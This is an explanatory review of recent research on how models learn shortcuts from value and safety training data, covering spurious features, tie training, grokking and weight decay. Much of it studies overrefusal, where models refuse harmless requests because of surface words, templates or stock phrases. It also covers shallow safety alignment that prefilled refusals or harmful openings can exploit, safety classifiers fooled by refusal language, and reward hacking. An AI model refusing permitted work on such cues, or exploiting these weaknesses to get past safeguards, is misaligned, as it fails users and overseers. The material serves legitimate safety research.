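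Ashkinaze and colleagues took six of their values from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and five from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. They combined these with 20 surface preferences, which crowdworkers had rated as shallow, and with eight settings such as healthcare and finance.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta averaged 0.30, and all scored below 0.5, ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Size made little difference. In five comparisons within the same model family, the smaller model scored higher three times, and the average gap was 0.07. The models did best when the user's value was respect for tradition (0.51), and honesty was among their worst values.

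Telling the models to predict from the user's "underlying values and not their shallow preferences" raised the average only to 0.33. Asking them to write a short rationale before answering lowered the average to 0.25, perhaps because the rationales often mentioned the surface features. All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not hold for current models.

### What a score of 0.30 shows

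The examples are in the prompt, and reading a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. The models therefore generalized from the surface feature without memorizing the examples in their weights, so limiting that kind of memorization could not have prevented this generalization. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the benchmark tests inductive biases acquired in earlier training, meaning the models' tendency to prefer one explanation when several fit the data.

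Here, two explanations fit the data equally well. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after the model has seen the examples:

$$\frac{P(\text{value}\mid\text{examples})}{P(\text{surface}\mid\text{examples})} = \frac{P(\text{examples}\mid\text{value})}{P(\text{examples}\mid\text{surface})}\times\frac{P(\text{value})}{P(\text{surface})}$$

If a user who cares about avoiding harm and a user who likes frequent updates would have made all the same choices, the first fraction on the right is 1. The odds then don't change, however many examples the model sees. This fits the results, since the average score was 0.31 with the fewest examples and 0.30 with 20 and with 40.

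A model that predicts from the surface preference is therefore not making a logical mistake. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theory paper about getting AI systems to report what they know, likewise points out that even if every training label is correct, an agent might learn either to answer correctly or to answer as its human engineer would, because both policies do equally well in training. As in the safety dataset without exceptions, there is nothing to memorize, and the model's prior bias determines what it learns.

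The result with explicit instructions is stronger evidence of a weakness in the models, because they were told to go by values. But a model still has to work out which value the user holds. When Ashkinaze and colleagues stated the value outright, without the conflicting surface preference, models picked the matching option 95% of the time. The models seem to recognize a value when someone names it, but have trouble inferring it from the user's choices.

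People might have trouble with that too. Crowdworkers picked the matching option 91% of the time, but they had been told the value, and the study has no human score on the main test. The surface preferences are also not always clearly separate from the values. In the legal trial, one example suggests that regular updates may help prevent problems, so a reader could reasonably take frequent updates as a way of avoiding harm. Ashkinaze and colleagues say that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores.

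### The same separation in fine-tuned models

In 2026, researchers ran similar tests on models fine-tuned on the examples. The broadest are in *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to sort passages into two classes that differed in two ways at once. For example, one class was code in Spanish and the other was prose in English. When they then tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

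They repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, training on both possible combinations of each pair. They then gave each feature a single strength score, like a chess rating. The difference between two features' scores predicted which one the model would follow in 92% of the pairs left out when calculating the scores.

Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest features, and language was among the strongest. In one test, the researchers trained the model to distinguish emotional passages containing lies from calm, truthful ones. They then gave it a calm passage in which every sentence was false. The model grouped it with the calm, truthful passages, with odds of about 270 to 1.

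Classifying a passage differs from acting on a value, but the researchers found a similar pattern when they trained models to behave differently on the two classes. Refusals scored +0.83 and expressions of caution +0.60, on a scale where +1 means the behavior always follows the feature the classifier had picked and 0 means no relation. Training with DPO instead of SFT made almost no difference.

The safety features became stronger in a model with 27 billion parameters, especially harmfulness. Naming the intended feature in the training prompt also worked well there, even for lying. These results are more encouraging than those from the Deep Value Benchmark, where neither model size nor instructions helped much. The post's author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right.

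The researchers also added a third group of passages, in which the two features disagreed and the label followed the weaker one. In 69% of cases, the model then handled the fourth, unseen group correctly. The failures occurred when one feature was much stronger than the other, and they mostly involved safety behaviors such as lying.

A model can fail on the fourth group, harmful requests that don't contain "kill", without memorizing anything. If a developer trains it only on the other three groups, including harmless requests that contain the word, such as the one about the Python process, the data fit both "refuse if the request is harmful" and "refuse if the request is harmful and contains the word". A model that learned the second rule would still answer the question about the neighbour's brakes. To exclude that rule, the developer needs harmful requests without the word.

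A reward can teach a shortcut even when it is always correct. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained with a correct reward on data where an answer's position correlated with whether it was correct. The training shifted their behavior even on data unlike their training data. Further training without the position cue reversed the shift, but unevenly.

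Ordinary preference data probably contain many such overlaps. To study single values, Liu and colleagues selected pairs of responses from existing preference datasets for each of 66 values. They used a language model's estimates of how likely a judge who held the value would be to prefer the first response, the second, or neither. In a pair selected for honesty, the more honest response may also be longer or more formal, so a model trained on such pairs could learn any of these differences.

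### Training on ties

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) study this problem for DPO and reward models in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, training leaves some weight on spurious features even with unlimited data. The main assumptions are that the model scores a response by adding up a fixed set of weighted features and that training changes those weights only slightly.

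*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers' own summary of the work, reports a test on a small neural network. When the researchers reversed the correlation between the spurious features and the right choice, the network's accuracy was about 25%, and it stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. If the network had relied on the spurious features because it could memorize the exceptions, 64 times as much data would probably have made memorizing them harder and raised accuracy.

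The remedy that Moya and colleagues propose is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses, and to label them at random or include each pair in both orders. Let *m* be the margin by which the model prefers one response to the other. With both orders in the data, the loss for the pair is

$$-\log\sigma(m)-\log\sigma(-m)$$

The loss is smallest when *m* is zero, and any preference between the two responses raises it, from about 1.39 at *m* = 0 to 2.25 at *m* = 2. If one response is longer and the two are equally good, the model can reduce its loss only by giving less weight to length. The developer doesn't need to know which spurious features the model is using, as long as some of the tied responses differ in them.

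Moya and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they trained with DPO to recommend hotels. Which hotel was better depended on features such as price and star rating, but in the training data irrelevant features such as lobby size correlated almost perfectly with quality. In two of the three versions, they added ties equal to 30% of the training data.

| Accuracy (%) | No ties | Ties with similar irrelevant features | Ties with very different irrelevant features |
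|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation as in training | 92 | 91 | 92 |
| Correlation removed | 74 | 82 | 83 |
| Correlation reversed | 64 | 77 | 87 |

The improvement came with almost no loss of performance on data like the training set. It also depended on the kind of tie, so the extra data alone can't explain it. But the experiment used one small model on an artificial task with no moral content, and Moya and colleagues have not yet tested the method on sycophancy or other real failures.

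If each tied pair appears only once with a random label, a model with enough capacity might memorize the labels and keep its preference for the irrelevant features. Including each pair twice, with opposite labels, prevents this because no memorized answer can match both labels.

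## Refusals that depend on surface cues

Overrefusal is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. It shows which feature a model learned from refusal training, since a model that learned to detect harm should answer a harmless request regardless of its wording. In several 2026 experiments, researchers varied the requests or responses in the training data and counted the model's refusals afterward. Most of the faults they found were shortcuts that the model applied too widely, and the fixes that worked changed the data or targeted the shortcut.

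### How harmless wording becomes a reason to refuse

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) includes a training example in which a user asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet in an office and steal sensitive documents, and the response is a refusal. Only a few words in the request express the harm. The rest mention ordinary things (an office, a cabinet, documents) or are part of asking for an explanation. The training data don't identify which words justify the refusal, so the model can come to associate all of them with refusing. Xue and colleagues call the harmless ones refusal triggers.

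Suppose a model has one weight for the harmful words and one for the filing cabinet, and refuses when the total is high. The theft request contains both features, so training the model to refuse it raises both weights equally. If a user then asks about a filing cabinet without the harmful words, the total is still half what it was for the theft request, which may be enough for a refusal. Training the model to answer a question about the capital of France changes neither weight, because that question contains neither feature. Training it to answer a harmless question about a filing cabinet lowers the cabinet's weight, so the model must rely more on the harmful words to keep refusing the theft request.

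Xue and colleagues tested for triggers by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remove the harm from each harmful training request and keep everything else. The filing-cabinet request became a question about retrieving the documents legally and securely. GPT-4o then wrote three further versions, each less like the original. The third was "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment", which doesn't mention a cabinet. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything, using the loss

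$$\alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(\text{refusal}) \;+\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell(\text{helpful answer})$$

Here *ℓ* is the usual SFT loss on a response, and *α* sets the balance between the two kinds of example. When *α* is 1, the model trains on no harmless requests.

| Harmless requests refused (%) | Before training | Harmful data only (*α* = 1) | Harmless data added (*α* = 0.2) |
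|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, other wording kept | 3.63 | 100.00 | 71.37 |
| First rewrite | 3.23 | 100.00 | 70.56 |
| Second rewrite | 3.21 | 99.60 | 64.26 |
| Third rewrite | 2.01 | 96.39 | 45.38 |

In the last column, with harmless data in the mix, the refusal rate fell from 71.37% to 45.38% as the rewrites moved away from the originals, so refusal depended on wording left over from the originals. The rise from 3.63% to 100% is little evidence about triggers, because a model can fit data made up only of refusals by refusing everything.

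The same pattern could arise if the model had stored the training requests and refused anything close to one of them. The rewrites can't rule this out, since they all derive from requests in the training data. A counterfactual test would compare these rewrites with rewrites of similar requests that the model never trained on. However, the trained models also refused many requests that had no counterpart in the refusal data, which memorized examples can't easily explain.

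### 248 matched examples and 22,000 generic ones

Xue and colleagues next trained on 248 of the harmless rewrites, paired with helpful answers. They compared this with the more common practice of adding generic instructions, using about 22,000 examples from the public dataset Alpaca. The harmful training data were the same in both cases.

| Llama 3 version, trained with SFT (%) | Before training | 22,000 generic examples | 248 matched examples |
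|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics refused | 0 | 95.75 | 0.99 |
| Database tasks refused | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| General requests refused | 5 | 57.22 | 21.11 |
| Harmless lookalikes refused | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 |
| Harmful requests not refused (SorryBench) | 85.71 | 1.36 | 7.95 |
| Harmful requests not refused (HEx-PHI) | 84.55 | 0.00 | 2.12 |

The matched examples did far better with about a ninetieth of the data, but the model still refused many more harmless requests than before training, including most of the lookalikes. It also failed to refuse 7.95% of the harmful requests in SorryBench, compared with 1.36% when trained on generic data. Both figures are a great improvement on 85.71%, but a developer who cares most about rare, severe harms might not accept the difference. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, so these rates don't measure how harmful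 or helpful the other responses were.

Triggers alone don't easily explain why the model refused school mathematics, since a word problem about apples has little in common with a request to rob a filing cabinet. The model may have learned something even cruder, such as answering only requests that look like the generic examples. Refusals of mathematics also varied with the model and the training method. A version of Qwen2.5 refused 30.4% of the problems after training with generic data, and the Llama 3 version refused none when the researchers used RL instead of SFT. Their RL method included a KL penalty, which discourages the model from departing from its original behavior, so the comparison doesn't show that RL itself made the difference. RL with generic data still led the model to refuse 98.48% of the harmless lookalikes, against 57.09% with matched data. But matched data reduced safety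 more under RL than under SFT, and the model failed to refuse 25.33% of SorryBench requests, against 8.22% with generic data.

The results seem to depend heavily on how closely the harmless examples match the harmful ones. When Xue and colleagues trained on the second or third rewrites instead of the closest ones, refusal of general requests rose from 21.11% to 54.56% and 60.34%, respectively. The share of harmful SorryBench requests the model did not refuse fell to about 4%.

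Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit from adding harmless lookalikes in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals, and in one version added lookalikes from the test suite XSTest. On OR-Bench, another set of lookalikes, this raised the share of requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered from 34% to 53%, but Llama 3 8B stayed at 59%. The XSTest lookalikes were not rewrites of the harmful training requests, which may be why they helped less.

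XSTest gives the clearest evidence about memorization. Its safe prompts that resemble harmful ones overlapped with the training data, yet Qwen2.5-7B still refused about a quarter of them after training. If the model had memorized that these prompts were safe, it would have answered nearly all of them. It neither memorized this reliably nor learned to judge harm, so limiting memorization would not have helped.

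Lu and colleagues trace the problem to similarities that the model acquired in pretraining. After a training step on request *x*, the change in the probability of refusing another request *x′* is roughly proportional to how similar their gradients are:

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse}\mid x') \;\propto\; K(x',x)$$

When *K* is large, learning to refuse "How do I kill a person?" also makes the model more likely to refuse "How do I kill a Python process?" In samples of 25 prompts of each kind, *K* was high between harmful requests and the harmless prompts that resemble them, and it stayed roughly constant throughout refusal training. This fits Lu and colleagues' observation that refusal rates for both kinds of prompt rose together.

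To fix this, they lower *K* before refusal training by teaching the model's lower layers to represent harmful requests and harmless lookalikes differently, then run the usual SFT. On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B then answered 71% of requests and Llama 3 8B answered 85%. Safety scores stayed within two percentage points of those from ordinary training, although Llama 3 8B lost a few points on several knowledge tests. The method shows the model many examples of the difference between harmful requests and lookalikes, and doesn't depend on whether the model can memorize them.

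### Formatting first, then vocabulary

Safety data has surface cues besides words, such as the template, which is the set of markers that separate the turns of a chat. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals by reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, depended partly on this formatting. The paper follows one RL run and divides it into three phases.

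1. In the first 40 steps, the reward rose quickly. Overrefusal increased, and so did the gap between the model's safety with the template and without it. The model seemed to be learning to refuse when it saw the formatting.
2. Between steps 40 and 100, the gap narrowed while overrefusal kept rising. The reward was already close to its maximum. Liu and colleagues infer that the model was now relying on sensitive vocabulary.
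3. After step 100, the reward levelled off near 1 and the learning signal became very weak.

The last phase follows from how this kind of RL works. The algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to the same request and compares the reward *R* of each with the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

The advantage *Â_i* determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of response *i*, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every response gets a reward of 1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from that request. Learning can stop here without any memorization, because refusing based on vocabulary already earns almost full reward, whereas in the formal shortcut model it stopped because the classifier had memorized the exceptions. But the phases are an interpretation of training curves,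 and a model may well use both cues at once.

Liu and colleagues address each shortcut separately. To find the words that drive refusals, they hide each word of a harmful request in turn and measure how much the probability of refusal changes. GPT-4o then writes harmless requests containing the most influential words, and the researchers train the model to answer them helpfully. To reduce the model's reliance on formatting, they block its attention to the template and train it to give the same safe response as before. The results below are for a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters.

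| Training | Harmless requests refused (%) | Safety score (%) | Safety lost without the template (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 | 46.42 | 1.22 |
| Standard RL | 74.33 | 99.91 | 6.54 |
| RL with the vocabulary part | 28.67 | 98.40 | 12.94 |
| RL with the formatting part | 70.00 | 99.27 | 2.64 |
| RL with both parts | 31.00 | 97.07 | 3.63 |

The full method cut overrefusal by more than half and reduced safety by under three points. In a 14-billion-parameter model, overrefusal fell from 42.33% to 20.33% and safety from 99.53% to 95.01%. The 7-billion-parameter model was also more resistant, on average, to prompts designed to defeat its refusals.

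Each part of the remedy mostly affected its own shortcut. When the researchers used only the vocabulary part, the model became twice as dependent on formatting as it was under standard RL. Removing one shortcut can therefore strengthen another, and a developer who measured only overrefusal would have missed this increase.

Choosing influential words helped, but random words gave much of the same reduction in overrefusal. In a comparison using SFT and only the vocabulary part, harmless requests built around influential words lowered overrefusal from 48.67% to 28.00%, while safety fell by four points. Requests built around random words lowered overrefusal to 35.33%, about two-thirds of that improvement, but safety fell by ten points.

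These results suggest that the model learned shortcuts that generalize too widely, and the remedy is to add new requests on which those shortcuts fail. With the full method, the reward stayed between about 0.85 and 0.95 and the learning signal remained much stronger. Limiting memorization would not have had this effect, because the model had little left to learn from the original requests.

Many existing datasets probably cause the same problem. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that safety datasets overuse cues with overtly negative connotations, which causes substantial duplication. Removing the duplicates would still leave these cues in the remaining requests.

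### Stock refusal phrases

The responses can also encourage a shortcut. A typical refusal in a safety dataset begins with a stock phrase, such as an apology, and then gives reasons. To separate the two, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, changing only the responses between versions. In the version with reasons alone, the model responds to a question about blowing up a house by explaining that this is illegal and dangerous, without saying that it can't help.

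The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. OKTest, like XSTest, contains harmless requests that look harmful, so answering a higher share is better on both. MaliciousInstruct contains harmful requests, so answering a lower share is better.

| Safety responses in training | XSTest answered (%) | OKTest answered (%) | MaliciousInstruct answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39 | 41 | 2 |
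| Stock refusal only | 48 | 44 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44 | 46 | 4 |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then reasons | 55 | 55 | 2 |
| Reasons only | 71 | 60 | 6 |

Removing the stock phrase nearly doubled the share of XSTest requests that the model answered, but compliance on MaliciousInstruct also rose slightly, from 2% to 6%. Compliance stayed at 2% on AdvBench, a second set of harmful requests, and average compliance barely changed on four tests designed to get around refusals. The results were similar for Mistral 7B.

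When the researchers put the polite opening in front of every safety response, the model answered far fewer harmless requests than with reasons alone, even though the opening contains no refusal or mention of safety. Any fixed opening seems to give the model an easy pattern to learn, in which risky words in the request predict the first words of the response. Varying the refusal weakened this pattern but didn't remove it.

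Kim and Kim also tested whether the stock refusal phrase ties refusal to particular words, and found a link that was stronger for some words than others. They divided the 256 harmful requests among five keywords and added the phrase only to the roughly 51 responses for one keyword. When the keyword was "shoot", the share of new, harmless "shoot" requests that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the shares for the other keywords mostly changed little. The effect was weaker for "kill", with a fall from 82% to 76%, or three requests out of 50. For "money", the share fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the phrase was added for any of the other keywords.

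The evidence again suggests that the model learned a shortcut rather than memorizing examples. The test requests were new, so the model must have generalized from the training data. In another experiment, Kim and Kim put a few example conversations in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. Llama 3.1 8B answered 81% of XSTest requests when the safety examples gave only reasons, and 52% when they also contained a stock refusal. As with the Deep Value Benchmark, the effect doesn't require storing the examples in the model's weights.

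The model also answered more XSTest requests when the reasons named the requested action (80%) than when they referred only to "this kind of behavior" or something similar (66%). The specific reasons give the model information about harm that a stock phrase lacks.

### When a safety classifier trusts a refusal

Developers often use a safety classifier, a separate model, to judge whether a response is harmful. These classifiers, too, can learn a shortcut from stock refusals. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset for training safety classifiers. Of its 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, and all of these are labeled unharmful.

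Even if all the labels are correct, a classifier can fit them by learning either of two rules. It can judge what a response would help someone do, or it can treat refusal language as a sign that the response is safe. The second rule fails when a response contains both a refusal and harmful content. Feng and colleagues found that classifiers trained on WildGuardMix or a similar dataset, GR-Train, often missed the harmful content in such responses. They call this reliance on refusal language the refusal-cue shortcut.

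WildGuardMix contains no refusals labeled "harmful", so a classifier trained on it has no exceptions to memorize. GR-Train contains 114 among its 19,750 refusals. A classifier could memorize those 114 and keep the shortcut, as in the formal model, or it could get them wrong. The audit doesn't show which happens. In either case, the classifier needs many more mixed responses to learn from.

A more varied dataset seems to help. Aegis2 includes 5,200 additional safe responses. Some refuse, and others explain the danger, offer different help or change the subject. Classifiers trained on Aegis2 or on data derived from it were much less affected, but they also differ from the others in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. In three classifier families with a smaller and a larger version, the smaller one was generally more affected, by six to seven percentage points on average, so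 less capacity did not protect these classifiers from the shortcut.

Feng and colleagues also reduced the shortcut in seven classifiers without retraining them, by switching off small sets of internal components that contributed to it. On one test set, the share of harmful responses missed because of refusal language fell from 16.4% to 3.4% on average. The classifiers' ability to recognize real refusals, which use the same language, barely changed.

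The shortcut could also distort research on refusals. Several of the safety studies use Llama Guard classifiers, and Feng and colleagues found the shortcut in Llama Guard 3. A model that apologizes and then gives harmful help might therefore receive too high a safety score.

### Why refusal training concentrates on the first words

A stock phrase also affects how deeply refusal training changes a model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. In the paper's test, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

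They compared the chat model with the base model, which had been through pretraining but not refusal training. At each position *k* in a harmful response, they measured how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here *x* is the request, *y*_{<*k*} is the response so far, and *π* gives each model's probabilities for the next token. The KL divergence *D*_KL is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so once a response had got past its opening without a refusal, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

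Refusal training can work just by making the opening words of a refusal more likely, because the base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues began its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share fell to 2.1% without any safety training.

This is also a small change to the model. Suppose the base model opens with a refusal 10% of the time, and training must raise this to 99%. The KL divergence for that choice is

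$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.10} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.90} \approx 2.2$$

A penalty on departures from the base model may favor shallow refusals. If the model begins a refusal and then continues as the base model would, the rest of the response adds nothing to the penalty. Deeper changes would increase the penalty without improving the score on ordinary requests.

Neither SFT nor RL normally corrects this. The human-written examples used in SFT almost never include responses that start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. In RL, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a response that begins harmfully, so training seldom penalizes a harmful continuation.

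*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect through the size of the training signal at each position. Autoregressive consistency is a language model's tendency to continue a response in the way it began. Formally, for any small *ε*, there is a position after which the base model gives the next token in the training response a probability above 1 − *ε*. As in the formal shortcut model, the training signal is proportional to the error, which is 0.95 for a token with a probability of 0.05 and 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. The later words of a refusal are easy to predict once it has begun, so training on them barely changes the weights.

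Lyu and colleagues prove that under this assumption, for both SFT and DPO, the gradient at later positions shrinks in proportion to √*ε*, so with small enough training steps, the model's later predictions stay close to the base model's. But in the two base models they measured, the probability of later tokens levelled off at around 0.5. That is high for ordinary prose, where several words are often possible, but it still leaves an error of around 0.5. The theory therefore explains why the early tokens get the strongest signal better than how little the later ones change. Much of the remaining signal may also affect which of several equivalent phrases the model uses rather than whether it refuses.

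Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, offer a second explanation. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive a training signal from many positions, whereas a late token contributes mainly to its own prediction. On a Llama 3.1 model, the divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 about twenty tokens later. Both explanations could be true, but training on refusals whose later sentences are specific and hard to predict would help show which matters more. This training should change the model more deeply if predictability is the main cause, while the content of those sentences should matter less if position is.

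Shallow refusals involve little memorization in the counterfactual sense because so many examples share the same few openings, so making individual examples harder to memorize would leave those openings just as easy to learn. The remedies instead train the model to recover when a response has started badly. Qi and colleagues found that this often made refusals more robust, but Lyu and colleagues found that it helped less when a response turned harmful later. Training on recovery at many points in the response worked better. Prateek Mittal, a co-author of the 2024 work, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary but not sufficient.

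*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the refusal training of current models as shallow. Its method trains the model to write an assessment of the request before deciding how to respond. The trained model then differs from one without this training throughout the assessment, and most near the decision, rather than only in the opening words.

Deeper refusals can still depend on the wrong cue. Xue and colleagues repeated their filing-cabinet experiment on Llama 2 with a form of SFT designed to make refusals deeper. Before this training, the model refused 22.18% of the requests that GPT-4o had rewritten to remove the harm. It refused 94.73% of them after training on only harmful requests, and 66.94% after training on both harmful and harmless ones.

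## Weight decay and grokking

The shortcuts behind overrefusal fitted the training data so well that they left little error for training to correct. Small networks trained on arithmetic sometimes learn the general rule even after fitting their training data by memorizing it, without any new examples. Researchers call this grokking, and many attribute it to weight decay. If language models learned values in the same way, developers could make those values more robust by training for longer with stronger weight decay.

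### Generalization long after a perfect fit

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in a roughly 400,000-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed limit as hours do on a clock, so 60 + 50 is 13 modulo 97. They represented each number as a separate symbol, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations.

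In the best-known run, the researchers trained the network on half of the division problems modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy on the training problems was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the test problems barely improved for the first 100,000 steps, but was also close to perfect after about a million.

That run used no weight decay, because Power and colleagues wanted to show how late generalization can begin. In another task, combining permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved the training data the network needed, compared with most of the other changes they tried. When the network trained on 25% to 30% of the possible equations, removing 1% of the data increased the typical time to generalize by 40% to 50%. With much more data, test accuracy rose along with training accuracy, with hardly any delay.

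### How a network learned to add on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside a network during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs. By examining its weights and activations, they found that the trained network turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It gives each possible answer *c* to the problem *a* + *b* a score of roughly

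$$\sum_{k} \cos\!\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

For the correct answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1. The network used five values of *k*, which the researchers call key frequencies. One frequency would not be enough, because with *k* = 14 an answer off by 8 still scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, that wrong answer scores only about 1.4 in total, and the correct one scores 5.

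The researchers checked this account by removing frequencies from the network's output. When they removed the key frequencies, the network did no better than chance, but removing the others slightly improved its performance.

They could then measure how much the network relied on this method at each stage of training. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

1. **Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400).** The network fits the training pairs without using the key frequencies, and its loss on new pairs remains high.
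2. **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** The network's answers on the training pairs depend more and more on the key frequencies. Its weights shrink, but its loss on new pairs stays flat.
3. **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** The network loses its memorized answers, its weights shrink sharply and its loss on new pairs suddenly falls.

The network therefore learns the rule gradually, well before its test accuracy rises. The memorized part presumably distorts the network's answers on new pairs until weight decay removes it.

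Weight decay can do this because it continues after the network has fitted its data. At each step, it shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) times the decay strength. That fraction was 0.1% in this experiment, so a weight that nothing reinforces would fall to 37% of its size after 1,000 steps and to 0.03% after 8,000, about the length of the circuit-formation phase. Weaker decay made grokking take much longer, and without weight decay or some other regularization, these networks did not grok.

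### Why weight decay can favor the rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why the rule wins. A circuit is a mechanism inside a network that computes an output. In their account, the network contains one circuit that memorizes and another that generalizes, and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2$$

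The first term measures how poorly the network fits the training data, *θ* stands for all its weights, and *α* is the strength of weight decay. Even with perfect accuracy, the network can reduce the first term by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. The second term penalizes larger weights. Training therefore strengthens the more efficient circuit, the one that produces equally confident answers with smaller weights.

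Memorizing becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because the network has to store each new example. A general rule already gives the right answer for new examples, so it needs no extra storage. If memorizing takes 1 unit of storage per example and the rule takes 500 units in total, the rule is more efficient once the dataset has more than 500 examples.

| Training examples | Cost of memorizing | Cost of the rule | Weight decay favors |
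|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 500 | memorizing |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | neither |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 500 | the rule |

At the critical dataset size, here 500 examples, memorizing the answers and using the rule incur the same weight decay penalty. A network trained on 2,000 examples may still memorize them first if memorizing is faster than learning the rule, but weight decay then gradually replaces the memorized answers with the rule.

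Suppose that the network has learned the rule and continues training on only 200 of those examples. The rule still gives the right answer for all of them, but the weight decay penalty for memorizing them would be 300 units lower. Weight decay then pushes the network toward memorizing, and the network loses the rule, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. Stronger weight decay wouldn't prevent this, because doubling *α* doubles both penalties and leaves the critical size at 500.

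Varma and colleagues predicted both effects and confirmed them. They trained networks on every modular addition problem until accuracy reached 100%, then continued training them on smaller subsets. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining problems fell sharply to nearly zero, and the results were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. They also found partial generalization near that size. Of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six clearly ended up between chance and perfect accuracy. One network reached 83%.

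### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the efficiency explanation is incomplete, because Power's best-known run had no weight decay. They suggest that some other part of training may also favor smaller weights. But in *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks generalized on modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weights grew. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) proposes that generalization depends on the size of each training step relative to the weights. Weight decay would then help by shrinking the weights, so that each step changes the network more.

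Other recent work supports a direct role for weight decay. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that, for a given network and training setup, grokking happened when the overall size of the weights fell to a particular value, which varied by only a few percent. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared rules for updating a network's weights. With four of them, the network fitted the training data but still had test accuracy near zero after 15,000 epochs. These rules can maintain weights that don't affect the training answers and that weight decay would otherwise remove.

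Weight decay is therefore probably one of several ways to cause grokking. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that weight decay can cause grokking even in a simple linear model, and that suitable training settings can lengthen or remove the delay before the model generalizes. Developers have no reason to want this delay. For values, they need the network to end up with the right rule, and the efficiency explanation gives a reason to doubt that it will.

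### The cheapest solution may be a shortcut

A network can fit modular addition data in only two main ways, by memorizing the examples or by learning the rule. With safety data, it can also learn a shortcut and memorize the exceptions.

Suppose a keyword rule requires 50 units, a harm rule requires 500, and each memorized example requires 1. The keyword rule is wrong on 100 of the 1,000 requests in the earlier dataset.

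| Solution | Cost of the rule | Memorized examples | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorize every request | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Keyword rule | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Harm rule | 500 | 0 | 500 |

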